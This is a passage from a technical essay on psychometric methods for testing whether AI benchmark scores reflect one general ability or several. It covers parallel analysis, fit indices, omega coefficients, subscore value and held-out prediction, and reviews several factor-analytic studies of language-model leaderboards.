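Critics accepted that general factors are common but disputed how much follows from that. *More than g-Factors* (2015), a reply to the article, notes that dominant factors appear especially when researchers use unrotated principal components. That method can exaggerate the general factor, as it did in the six-attribute example. The reply also calls a search for general factors alone "incomplete at best and detrimental at worst" when the thing measured has several levels.

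The original studies do not always support the summary either. Ree and colleagues attributed 59% of the variance in performance ratings for a military job to a general factor, citing Lance, Teachout and Donnelly (1992). But that study explained 15 performance factors with four kinds of job proficiency and four factors for the source of the measurements. Teachout co-wrote both papers, which suggests that even researchers who know a complicated result can easily reduce it to a single percentage.

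A percentage also doesn't show what causes a general factor. Personality questionnaires produce one that correlates with job performance and well-being, and some researchers treat it as a real trait. However, people often report both their personality and these outcomes themselves, and someone with high self-esteem may give favourable answers to both sets of questions. The general factor would then seem to predict success without reflecting anything that causes it. Neutral wording can again be used to test this. According to Leising and colleagues, researchers have weakened the general factor by wording items neutrally, without significantly weakening the questionnaire's relationship to outside measures. At least part of the general factor therefore did not help predict those measures.

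Ree and colleagues have a stronger case with supervisors' ratings, where a general factor remains when different people do the rating and the dimensions add very little. But their broader conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the factor. A narrow dimension can account for a small share of the variance among the measures but most of the variance in a particular outcome. Whether it does depends on the outcome.

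### Mathematical and verbal tilt

The clearest evidence comes from *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007), a long-term study of 2,409 people in the top 1% of ability who had taken the SAT, an American university admissions test, by the age of 13. The researchers added each person's mathematical and verbal scores to get their level, and subtracted the verbal score from the mathematical one to get their tilt. A student with 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal has the same level as one with the scores reversed, but the opposite tilt.

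More than 25 years later, level helped predict whether people had notable creative achievements, while tilt was critical for predicting the field. People with a mathematical tilt were more likely to hold patents or academic posts in science and engineering, and those with a verbal tilt were more likely to have published novels or to hold posts in the humanities. These results are also hard to attribute to halo, because the predictor was a test score and the outcomes were matters of record.

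The sample probably makes tilt look more important than it would be in the whole population, because everyone in it had high general ability. Spearman blamed the same kind of selection for weak correlations among university students. Tilt may also predict careers partly because children who enjoy mathematics both practise it more and choose scientific careers. That explanation would matter for trying to change a child's future, but not for predicting it.

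The study is compatible with the finding that narrow abilities add little to predictions of training success or overall job performance. Those outcomes measure how well someone does overall, and in many jobs strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An admissions officer could use the sum of the two scores to predict which students will do well in general, but the sum would leave out the information most relevant to deciding between a place in physics and a place in literature.

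## How can one test whether a single dimension is enough?

The researchers who studied mathematical and verbal tilt could compare it with people's careers 25 years later. People comparing AI systems usually have only a table of scores from which to judge whether one number is enough. Psychologists and educational testers have developed several methods for this. The six-attribute example is a useful trial for these methods because its structure is known. Its three coding tests and three writing tests correlate at 0.7 within each block and 0.5 between blocks. The methods still give different answers, because some test for a second dimension and others measure how useful a second score would be.

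### Parallel analysis

Even random scores produce some eigenvalues larger than others. Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, uses simulation to estimate how large the eigenvalues would be by chance alone. As *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes it, the analyst generates perhaps 100 tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real table, and computes the eigenvalues of each. The analyst then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the average or the 95th percentile of the largest random ones, does the same for the second largest, and so on, stopping at the first real eigenvalue that falls below its threshold. According to *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling*, recent simulations showed no difference between using the average and using the 95th percentile.

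In the example, the first eigenvalue, 3.9, passes easily, but the second, 0.9, fails. Each random attribute contributes one unit of variance, so the six eigenvalues average exactly 1, and the second largest tends to lie above that average. This threshold approaches 1 as the sample grows but never falls below it. Parallel analysis therefore keeps one dimension whether the sample has 100 systems or a million.

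The comparison is hard for the second eigenvalue to pass. The first component takes 3.9 of the 6 units, which leaves 2.1 for the other five, an average of 0.42 each. The component that contrasts coding with writing has more than twice that average. But the random data have no dominant component, so much more variance is left for their second one. Zhu had the same problem with real benchmarks, where the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57 for 96 model configurations.

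The result also depends on how many tests the suite contains. With k tests in each block, the second eigenvalue is 0.3 + 0.2k. Adding one coding test and one writing test raises it from 0.9 to 1.1, which is enough to pass in a very large sample, even though the systems have not changed.

One remedy is to analyse common variance only. The analyst replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with an estimate of the variance that the attribute shares with the others. The usual estimate is the share of the attribute's variance that a regression on the other attributes explains, which is 0.59 here. The eigenvalues then fall to 3.49, 0.49 and four of −0.11. Random data have almost no common variance, so in a large sample their eigenvalues are close to 0, and the analysis keeps the second dimension because 0.49 is above that level. The method can keep small factors. In *Development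 and preliminary psychometric evaluation of a modified Chinese instrument*, which evaluates a questionnaire on diabetes and exercise, the first eigenvalue was 10.78 and the second only 0.59, but the second exceeded its threshold of 0.35, and the analysis kept three factors.

*Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* cites a simulation by Timmerman and Lorenzo-Seva in which Horn's original version was more accurate than one form of the common-variance version. *Searching for G*, a study of a short reasoning test, reports that the original version tends to keep a single component when the factors correlate highly. In the example, coding ability and writing ability correlate at 0.71. The common-variance version can mislead when loadings are below 0.40. Both versions have difficulty with fewer than 500 cases, and Zhu had about 100.

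### The fit of a single factor

Another approach is to assume a single factor and look at what it leaves unexplained. If all six attributes have equal loadings, a one-factor model predicts the same correlation for every pair. The best choice is the average of the fifteen correlations:

(6 × 0.7 + 9 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.58

The leftover correlations are then +0.12 within blocks and −0.08 between them. The standardised root mean square residual, or SRMR, condenses these into one number. It is the square root of the average squared leftover. The usual version also counts the six diagonal entries, where the leftover is 0, which makes 21 entries in all:

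SRMR = √[(6 × 0.12² + 9 × 0.08²) / 21] = 0.083

By convention, an SRMR of 0.08 or less is a good fit, so the one-factor model narrowly fails. It would pass, with an SRMR of 0.079, if the correlations within blocks were 0.69 instead of 0.70. Leaving out the diagonal would raise the original matrix's SRMR to 0.098. Real values can be much further from the threshold. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) analysed single subjects of the knowledge test MMLU and found SRMRs of 0.070 for high school psychology and 0.188 for abstract algebra.

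An average also hides the pattern of the leftovers. In the example, all six within-block leftovers are positive and all nine between-block ones are negative, which is much more informative than the average of 0.083. Analysts can look for such patterns with modification indices, which test, for each pair of items, whether the model would fit better if the two could correlate beyond what the factors explain. Hardy and colleagues computed these indices for many random selections of benchmark questions, to separate recurring patterns from quirks of particular questions.

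With few systems, sampling error hides the pattern. The standard error of a correlation r is roughly (1 − r²) / √(n − 1), where n is the number of systems. With 29 systems, the standard error is 0.10 for a correlation of 0.7 and 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5, which is about as large as the leftovers. With 1,000 systems, both standard errors are around 0.02, and the two blocks would be obvious.

### How reliable is the total, and what does it measure?

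The footballer ratings had a high Cronbach's alpha despite their four components. For k standardised attributes with an average correlation of r,

alpha = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

In the example this is 3.48 / 3.90 = 0.89. Only the average correlation enters the formula, so alpha cannot reveal the two blocks.

The omega coefficients do better because they start from a factor model. They use the earlier breakdown of the first component, which here is the plain average. Of its 3.9 units of variance, 3.0 come from the general factor, 0.6 come from the two blocks, and 0.3 are unique.

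| Index | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Consistency of the total, from the average correlation | 3.48 / 3.90 | 0.89 |
| Omega total | Share of the total's variance from all common factors | 3.6 / 3.9 | 0.92 |
| Omega hierarchical | Share of the total's variance from the general factor | 3.0 / 3.9 | 0.77 |

The gap between omega total and omega hierarchical is the part of omega total that comes from the two blocks. With a single factor, there would be no gap. Adding more tests brings alpha closer to 1 but doesn't close the gap. With 50 coding tests and 50 writing tests, alpha would be 0.99 and omega hierarchical 0.83.

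A high omega hierarchical supports reading the total score as a measure of the general factor, but it doesn't justify discarding the blocks. The total adds coding and writing scores together, which cancels the contrast between them. Because omega hierarchical describes only the total, it cannot show how useful that contrast is.

### Comparing factor models

Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about which attributes belong together. Each hypothesis implies a pattern of correlations, and the analyst chooses loadings that bring the implied pattern as close as possible to the real one. Four models are common:

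| Model | Correlation of two tests in one block | Correlation of two tests in different blocks | Best SRMR in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | Product of their loadings | Product of their loadings | 0.083 |
| Correlated factors | Product of their loadings | Product of their loadings × correlation between the factors | 0 |
| Higher-order | Product of their loadings | Product of their loadings × each block's loading on general ability | 0 |
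| Bifactor | Product of general loadings + product of narrow loadings | Product of general loadings | 0 |

Moving from one factor to two correlated factors adds only one parameter, the correlation between coding ability and writing ability, and removes all the misfit. This is strong evidence against the one-factor model, but the other three models fit equally well.

With only two blocks of tests, the data do not determine the bifactor loadings. The earlier calculation assumed that coding and writing depend equally on the general factor, which gave every test a squared general loading of 0.5. Squared loadings of 0.7 for coding and 0.357 for writing fit just as well, because they imply the same correlation between a coding test and a writing test, √(0.7 × 0.357) = 0.5. In that version the general factor is coding ability, and only the writing tests have a narrower factor. A third block, such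 as three tests of mathematics, would resolve the ambiguity, because the general loadings would then have to reproduce three between-block correlations instead of one.

Analysts usually judge fit by several indices as well as the SRMR. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and its traditional upper limit is 0.06. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures improvement over a model in which no variables correlate, and should be at least 0.95. As Hardy and colleagues point out, these limits come from simulations with 200 to 500 cases and fewer than 30 variables, so they may not suit a leaderboard with thousands of models.

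*The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* found that the bifactor model fit batteries of mental tests better in 164 of 166 comparisons. However, a higher-order model is a bifactor model with an added restriction. In the higher-order model, general ability affects the coding tests only through coding ability, so the ratio of general to narrow loading must be the same for every coding test. The bifactor model allows each test its own ratio, so it can always match the data at least as closely. Significance tests account for the extra loadings, but real test batteries also have small overlaps that neither model describes, such as a shared answer format, and the bifactor model has more freedom to absorb them.

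*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* gives three possible explanations for the bifactor model's better fit. The bifactor model may be correct. The fit indices may be biased towards it, in which case it should come out ahead too often even on data simulated from a higher-order model. Or the true structure may be a network, in which abilities affect one another directly and there is no general factor. Fitting better than the higher-order model does not by itself show which explanation is correct.

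Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the labels that assigned questions to benchmarks and refitted the models. Flexible models could still fit well with these meaningless groups. They then tested how well the models predicted answers left out of the fitting. The most flexible model, a bifactor model whose narrow factors could correlate, had the lowest RMSEA of the six. But given one correct and one incorrect held-out answer, it gave the correct one a higher probability of being correct only 77% of the time, against 95% for the ordinary bifactor model. A model's fit to the correlations was therefore a poor guide to how well it would predict new answers.

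### Haberman's rule for subscores

Whoever runs a leaderboard must still decide whether to publish a separate coding score. Educational testers face the same decision with subscores, which are scores on part of a test. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, based the decision on prediction error. A system's true coding score is the average it would get over endless coding tests like the three in the suite. The observed coding score is worth reporting if it predicts the true one with less error than the total score does.

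The measure of success is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which is the share of squared error a predictor removes compared with guessing the average for every system. For a subscore, this equals the subscore's reliability. The average of the three coding tests has a variance of 0.8, of which 0.7 is true variance. The average of all six tests has a variance of 0.65 and a covariance of 0.6 with the true coding score.

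- Coding average: 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875
- Total: 0.6² / (0.7 × 0.65) = 0.791

The coding average predicts better, so it adds value. A combination that gives the coding average a weight of 0.79 and the writing average a weight of 0.13 does slightly better, at 0.886. Writing scores help a little because they contain extra evidence about general ability.

The rule can support a separate score even when the other tests strongly indicate one dimension. Suppose coding and writing tests correlated at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The second eigenvalue would fall to 0.6 and the SRMR to 0.041, well within the limit. The coding average would still score higher, at 0.875 against 0.862. It would stop adding value only if coding ability and writing ability correlated above about 0.88.

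Many real subscores fail this test. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, work through an exam for prospective primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Subscore | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

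Only the mathematics subscore adds value. For a candidate with 12 points in mathematics and 75 overall, the subscore predicts a true mathematics score of 13.1, while the total predicts 18.3. The total predicts the true science score better than the science subscore does. In a survey of 25 tests, 16 had no subscore with added value, though several of them reported subscores anyway. Sinharay and colleagues attribute this to short subtests and to tests that were designed to measure one skill and only later divided into parts.

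Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut for people designing a test:

value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

The correlation is corrected for measurement error, and a ratio above 1 favours the subscore. For coding, the equation gives 1.15 + 0.51 × 0.875 − 0.67 × 0.714 = 1.12, close to the exact ratio of 0.875 / 0.791 = 1.11. In one medical exam, a subscore with a reliability of 0.73 had a ratio of only 0.8, because it correlated at 0.97 with the rest of the exam. Another subscore, with a reliability of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.69, had a ratio of 1.3.

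Haberman's rule compares two estimates, and *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) criticises it for ignoring their sampling error. Sinharay (2019) showed how to test whether the difference between the two estimates is larger than chance would produce. In a small sample, a result like 0.875 against 0.862 would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Even good subscores can measure a system's profile poorly. A buyer who wants to know whether a system is better at coding than at writing needs the difference between the two averages. This difference has a variance of 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, of which 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4 is true variance, so its reliability is only 0.67. Subtraction removes the general factor, which both averages measure well, but keeps the measurement error of both. For the system that scored 1 on every coding test and 0 on every writing test, the best estimate of the true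 difference is 0.67, not 1. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation around that estimate is 0.37, and there is about a 97% chance that the system is truly better at coding than at writing.

### Held-out prediction

Haberman's rule needs someone to define the subscores first. Held-out prediction does not. It tests whether several factors, whatever they represent, predict a score better than a single average does. Zhu's procedure has the following steps:

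1. Set one benchmark aside as the target.
2. Divide the systems into five groups and set one group aside.
3. Using only the other four groups, extract factors from the remaining benchmarks and fit an equation that predicts the target from them.
4. Predict the target for the group set aside, and repeat until every group has had its turn.
5. Do the same with a plain average of the remaining benchmarks in place of the factors, and compare the squared errors.

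An easy mistake in the third step is to extract the factors from all the systems at once, which leaks information about the test group into the prediction. The baseline matters too. In Zhu's data, the first factor alone predicted far worse than the plain average, so using that factor alone as the baseline would have made several factors look better than they were.

Suppose we want to predict scores on the first coding test. In a very large sample, the average of the other five tests explains 51% of the variance in those scores. Two factors, which here amount to separate weights for the two remaining coding tests and the three writing tests, explain 59%. The second dimension therefore improves prediction, even though ordinary parallel analysis would discard it. The gain can disappear in a small sample, where errors in estimating the extra weights may reduce accuracy more than the second factor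 improves it.

The method can only find structure that several benchmarks share. If a suite had one coding test and five writing tests, a coding factor could not improve the prediction, because no other test would measure coding. The other methods have the same limitation. A dimension that only one benchmark measures looks like variance unique to that benchmark, and the analyst needs a second test of the same ability, or an outcome outside the suite, to distinguish it from noise.

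### Humanity's Last Exam with 29 models

AI evaluations often have far more questions than models, the reverse of most human testing. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) asked whether scores in the eight subject categories of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reflect different abilities. They gave the 513 multiple-choice questions that need no image to 37 language models, and kept the 29 models that returned usable answers to at least 95% of the questions. They then excluded the 85 questions that no model answered correctly, which left 428 questions and 29 models.

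These questions form 91,378 pairs, and each correlation is calculated from 29 right-or-wrong answers per question. The resulting matrix had fewer independent dimensions than questions. It also implied that some combinations of questions had negative variance, which is impossible, so it was not a valid correlation matrix. Sharma and colleagues ruled out confirmatory factor analysis because its fit indices would have been meaningless.

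Sharma and colleagues used four simpler statistics instead, and ran simulations to learn what values each would take if the exam measured only one ability. The simulated exams had the same number of models and questions as the real one, with difficulties estimated from the real data. In other simulations, the subjects fell into two or three groups, each with its own ability, to test how often each statistic detected more than one ability.

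| Statistic | Real value | Average if there is one ability | Detection rate if abilities correlate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the first three components that subject explains | 0.035 | 0.031 | 97% |
| Gap between leftover correlations within and across subjects, in standard deviations | 0.016 | 0.006 | 72–87% |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one large subject and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 37–57% |
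| Median correlation between models' accuracy in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 50–56% |

With 29 models, a single ability would produce a correlation of about 0.81 between ability in mathematics and overall ability in the simulations, so the observed value of 0.81 is not good evidence of a separate mathematical skill. The first statistic is the most informative. It detected no separate abilities in the real data, although in 97% of simulations it detects abilities that correlate at 0.7, about the same as coding and writing in the six-attribute example. It detects abilities that correlate at 0.9 only about a third of the time.

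The last statistic is evidence against a single ability. Only 0.6% of the one-ability simulations produced a median correlation as low as 0.43, which is too rare to dismiss even after allowing for four tests. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a general factor dominates and that the subject scores do not support claims of distinct abilities, although models' rankings shift somewhat from subject to subject. The statistics may conflict because the real structure is unlike any they simulated. It could, for example, consist of eight small subject-specific strengths rather than two or three broad groups. They also note that their statistics could miss factors that cut across subjects.

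Sharma and colleagues were much more confident in an earlier version of the study, where their main evidence for a single factor was an omega hierarchical of 0.998. They calculated it from the loadings of a one-factor model, using a formula that divides variance between that factor and what is unique to each question, with no place for narrower factors. In the six-attribute example, the same calculation gives 0.89 instead of 0.77. With 428 questions, even loadings of 0.5 would give 0.99, so the result is bound to be close to 1. The 2026 version omits this index.

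### Yes/no items, missing scores and near-duplicate models

Right-or-wrong answers distort ordinary correlations. Suppose 10% of models answer one question correctly, 90% answer another correctly, and every model that gets the hard one also gets the easy one. The two questions could depend on the same ability, but their correlation is only 0.11. Questions of similar difficulty therefore correlate more strongly, and an analyst may mistake a difference in difficulty for a separate dimension. Tetrachoric correlations correct for this by estimating the relationship between the continuous abilities behind the answers, but they need data from many models. *Searching for G* warns that parallel analysis can also go wrong when 80–90% of answers to an item fall in one category. On Humanity's Last Exam, 83% of answers to the average question were wrong.

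Missing answers can create a dimension or hide one. In the Humanity's Last Exam study, some models returned empty outputs or failed to respond, and for several models the gaps were concentrated in particular subjects. Counting those gaps as errors would have made these models look weak in those subjects. Filling them with each question's average avoids this but tends to weaken correlations. Dropping incomplete cases is safer but can discard most of the data. Only 96 of the 421 configurations in Zhu's data had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

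Near-duplicate systems make a sample look larger than it is. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models. If each of 29 systems appeared ten times in a table, the correlations would not change, but parallel analysis would treat the table as 290 independent systems and lower its thresholds. In held-out prediction, a copy of a test system may be in the training data. Zhu guarded against this by repeating the comparison with one row for each of 89 base models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same model again reduces noise in its answers but does not add an independent case.

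| Method | Question | What it can miss | Small samples | Yes/no items | Missing scores | Near-duplicate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | Is each eigenvalue larger than chance would give? | A modest dimension behind a strong first one | Higher thresholds, so fewer dimensions | Uneven items distort the count | Filled-in averages shrink real structure | Thresholds too low |
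| One-factor fit (SRMR) | Does one factor reproduce the correlations? | A consistent pattern of small leftovers | Sampling error raises the SRMR | Differences in difficulty look like misfit | Each correlation may rest on different systems | Quirks of one model family look like structure |
| Omega hierarchical | How much of the total's variance is general? | The value of contrasts that cancel in the total | Unstable loadings | Results depend on the type of correlation | Biased loadings | False precision |
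| Confirmatory comparison | Which proposed structure fits best? | Groupings nobody proposed | May be impossible to run | Needs tetrachoric correlations and many cases | Gaps within one subject can mimic a factor | Extra factors look significant |
| Haberman's rule | Does a subscore predict its true value better than the total does? | Dimensions without a subscore | Close results may be chance | Works on sums of items, but needs enough of them | Gaps counted as errors can look like reliable weakness | Sampling error looks too small |
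| Held-out prediction | Do several factors beat the plain average? | A dimension that only one benchmark measures | Extra weights may cost more than they gain | Single answers are hard to predict, so totals work better | Fewer complete cases | Copies leak into the training data |

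## How many dimensions do AI benchmark suites show?

Researchers applying these methods to AI benchmarks report anything from one dimension to eight. The early studies already disagreed. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on twelve tests, whose scores correlated at 0.73 on average, and emphasised a single general factor.

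Newer studies disagree about the number of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports one. Zhu also found one, using a rule fixed in advance. Hardy and colleagues prefer a general factor with six narrower ones. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) builds a general factor into its model and adds others that are not tied to particular benchmarks.

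| Study | Models | Tests | Method or rule | Dimensions | Strength of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Maximum-likelihood factor analysis | 3 | – |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Bayesian factor model | 1 general, a few minor | Mean correlation between tests 0.73 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 | – |
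| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks, by question | General factor built into the model | 1 general, several others | – |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 | 79.4% of total variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks, by question | Comparison of six structures | 1 general, 6 narrower | – |

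Findings differ much less on the first dimension than on the rest. Whether a study finds one, three or eight dimensions depends heavily on its methods, so the counts are not competing estimates of the same quantity.

### One factor on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard

Haznitrama and colleagues examined what ordinary benchmarks measure before introducing their own tests, adapted from neuropsychology. They factor-analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The factor therefore explains at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark, so each one mainly measures what all ten have in common.

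Zhu's scores come from the same leaderboard, so the result is not an independent confirmation. But Zhu's test was stricter, because Zhu fixed the rules for choosing benchmarks and models, and the thresholds for each hypothesis, before the analysis. Of 548 model configurations on the leaderboard in July 2026, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to qualify, and 96 had scores on all twelve. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of 12, far above its threshold of 1.79, and the second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, which was below its threshold.

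Zhu focused on four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. One of them, GDPval, rates models by comparing their work on professional tasks in pairs. If these benchmarks measure something that academic tests miss, they might form a factor of their own. To support this hypothesis, Zhu's plan required parallel analysis to keep such a factor after an adjustment for release date. All four benchmarks also had to load at least 0.40 on that factor, and higher on it than on any other. Parallel analysis again kept only one factor for the whole set, so the hypothesis failed.

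Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, as an exploration:

| Benchmark | Type | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Economic | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | Economic | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| τ³-Banking | Economic | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench | Economic | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Coding | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
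| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench | Instruction following | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| CritPt | Physics research | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

(A loading can exceed 1 when the factors correlate, because it is then a regression weight.) The economic benchmarks load on the same factor, but so do a hard coding test (Terminal-Bench Hard) and a test of broad knowledge (AA-Omniscience). Terminal-Bench Hard is arguably economic too, and Zhu's original plan classed it that way. AA-Omniscience is harder to explain, since it consists of factual questions and penalises wrong answers. The loadings are also imprecise: when Zhu resampled the models, the loading for τ²-Bench ranged from 0.10 to 0.78.

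The failed hypothesis is only weak evidence that economic benchmarks measure the same thing as the others. Zhu's third factor correlates at 0.67 with the first and 0.72 with the second, about the same as coding and writing ability in the six-attribute example. Parallel analysis did not separate those two abilities either, although the example was built with a difference between them. Zhu's data are therefore compatible both with no separate economic dimension and with a real one that parallel analysis could not detect.

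The first factor's 74.5% share of common variance probably understates the strength of the first dimension. Zhu's three factors together account for 10.45 of the 12 units of variance, and the first accounts for 7.79 of those. But the first principal component captures 9.53 units, of which at most 1 can be variance unique to single benchmarks. If the three factors reproduce the correlations, some single dimension must therefore account for at least 8.53 of the 10.45 units, or 82%. The first factor's share can be lower because maximum likelihood, the estimation method, gives most weight to benchmarks with little unique variance, so the first factor doesn't necessarily cover the most common variance. When Zhu used ranks instead of raw scores, the first factor's share rose to 94.5%.

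### Eight factors from 44 tasks

Maimon and colleagues collected their own scores for 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks. The model chooses an answer in 25 of the tasks and writes one in the other 19. They ran three versions of the prompt for each task and averaged the scores. They kept eight factors, using a rule that keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1 and a target of explaining 85% of the variance.

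Maimon and colleagues named the factors with help from two language models, which summarised the tasks with the highest loadings. The names cover general language understanding, entailment and bias, long documents, truthful instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks with similar formats sometimes loaded mainly on different factors. Two question-answering sets, GPQA and TriviaQA, did so, they say, because GPQA requires scientific derivation and TriviaQA mostly requires finding evidence.

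The eight factors were fairly stable. Maimon and colleagues measured how far the factors rotated when they changed the data or the number of factors, where 0° means no change and 90° means nothing in common. Removing a random 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14°, and removing any one task rotated them by at most 2.4°. Extracting nine or ten factors rotated the original eight by no more than 26°, but extracting six or seven merged or lost some of them, with angles of 43° to 60°.

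These checks are weaker than they look because each reanalysis shares most of its data with the original. If a few of the 60 models happen to do well on the same unrelated tasks, most of those models will remain after 30% of the sample is removed. A new set of models would be a better test. Maimon and colleagues came close to this when they fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and used those factors to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The error was three to four times as large for the newer models. They still concluded that the newer models had moved within the same space of skills, but the larger error could also mean that the structure had changed.

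Some factors also have much better support than others. The long-document factor has loadings between 0.79 and 0.88 on eight tasks, including two sets of news articles to summarise and several sets of questions about a passage. The strongest loading on the social and ethical factor is only 0.38, for a task about toxic comments, so the factor explains about 14% of that task's variance. Its next strongest loadings are negative, on BIG-bench (a broad mixture of tasks) and on news summaries. It is hard to see why ethical judgement would produce that pattern.

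The scoring method may explain part of the factor structure. DeepSeek-R1, used as an AI judge, graded the written answers, while the other tasks had fixed answers. Several tasks on the long-document factor involve written answers, and most tasks on the general-understanding factor involve choosing an answer. If the judge gave higher scores to certain models' style, the written tasks could correlate whatever skill they require. This can't explain everything, since DailyDialog, a written task, has a loading of 0.78 on general understanding. Grading the same answers with a second judge would show how much of the separation between the factors depends on the first judge.

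### Six structures for over 4,000 models

Zhu and Maimon and colleagues derived their factors from the data. Hardy and colleagues instead proposed six factor structures and tested them against answers to individual questions. Their data covered submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard up to March 2025 and about 20,700 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning), GPQA (graduate science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories), MATH (hard mathematics) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

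Fitting the six structures to all the questions at once would have taken too much computation, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small random sample of questions from each benchmark, estimated the correlations among all the sampled questions and fitted each structure to those correlations. They repeated this 400 times and combined the results with a regression that allowed for differences between samples.

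| Structure | What it assumes | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | Held-out AUC | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | A separate ability for each benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.090 | 0.344 | 0.215 | 0.953 | 0.215 |
| One factor | One ability behind every answer | 0.059 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.915 | 0.248 |
| Correlated factors | An ability for each benchmark, free to correlate | 0.054 | 0.804 | 0.123 | 0.731 | 0.349 |
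| Higher-order | General ability acts through the six benchmark abilities | 0.054 | 0.803 | 0.123 | 0.938 | 0.223 |
| Bifactor | General ability and six independent narrower ones | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.113 | 0.954 | 0.208 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the narrower abilities can correlate | 0.043 | 0.886 | 0.096 | 0.771 | 0.321 |

RMSEA, CFI and SRMR measure how well each structure reproduces the correlations. A better fit gives a higher CFI but a lower RMSEA and SRMR. The held-out AUC is the probability that a statistical model of the answers ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The held-out error is the average gap between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the actual result, scored 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect.

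The correlated bifactor model fits best but predicts poorly, and its AUC is even lower, at 0.58, when measured by the median over samples instead of the regression estimate. The ordinary bifactor model fits second best and predicts best, and in every sample it fitted significantly better than each simpler structure. Hardy and colleagues preferred it for these reasons and because its results are easier to interpret.

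However, the prediction results give little support to the general factor. A model with independent factors predicts held-out answers almost exactly as well as the bifactor model (AUC 0.953 against 0.954, with standard errors of about 0.01). That makes sense because a system's other answers on MATH are a good guide to its next answer on MATH, whether or not mathematics is related to anything else. The general factor matters for explaining correlations between benchmarks, which the independent-factor model fits badly (CFI 0.344).

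The bifactor model doesn't fit well by the usual standards either. Its RMSEA meets the conventional limit of 0.06, but so does the one-factor model's. None of the six structures comes close to a CFI of 0.95, and none has an SRMR below 0.08. These limits may not suit data this large, as Hardy and colleagues argue, but an SRMR of 0.113 still means the typical gap between the observed and predicted correlations is about 0.11.

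The six narrower factors are also unequal. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably each factor could be scored, first with an independent factor for each benchmark and then with the general factor removed:

| Factor | Independent factors | Bifactor |
|---|---|---|
| General | – | 0.85 |
| IFEval | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.62 | 0.25 |
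| MuSR | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |

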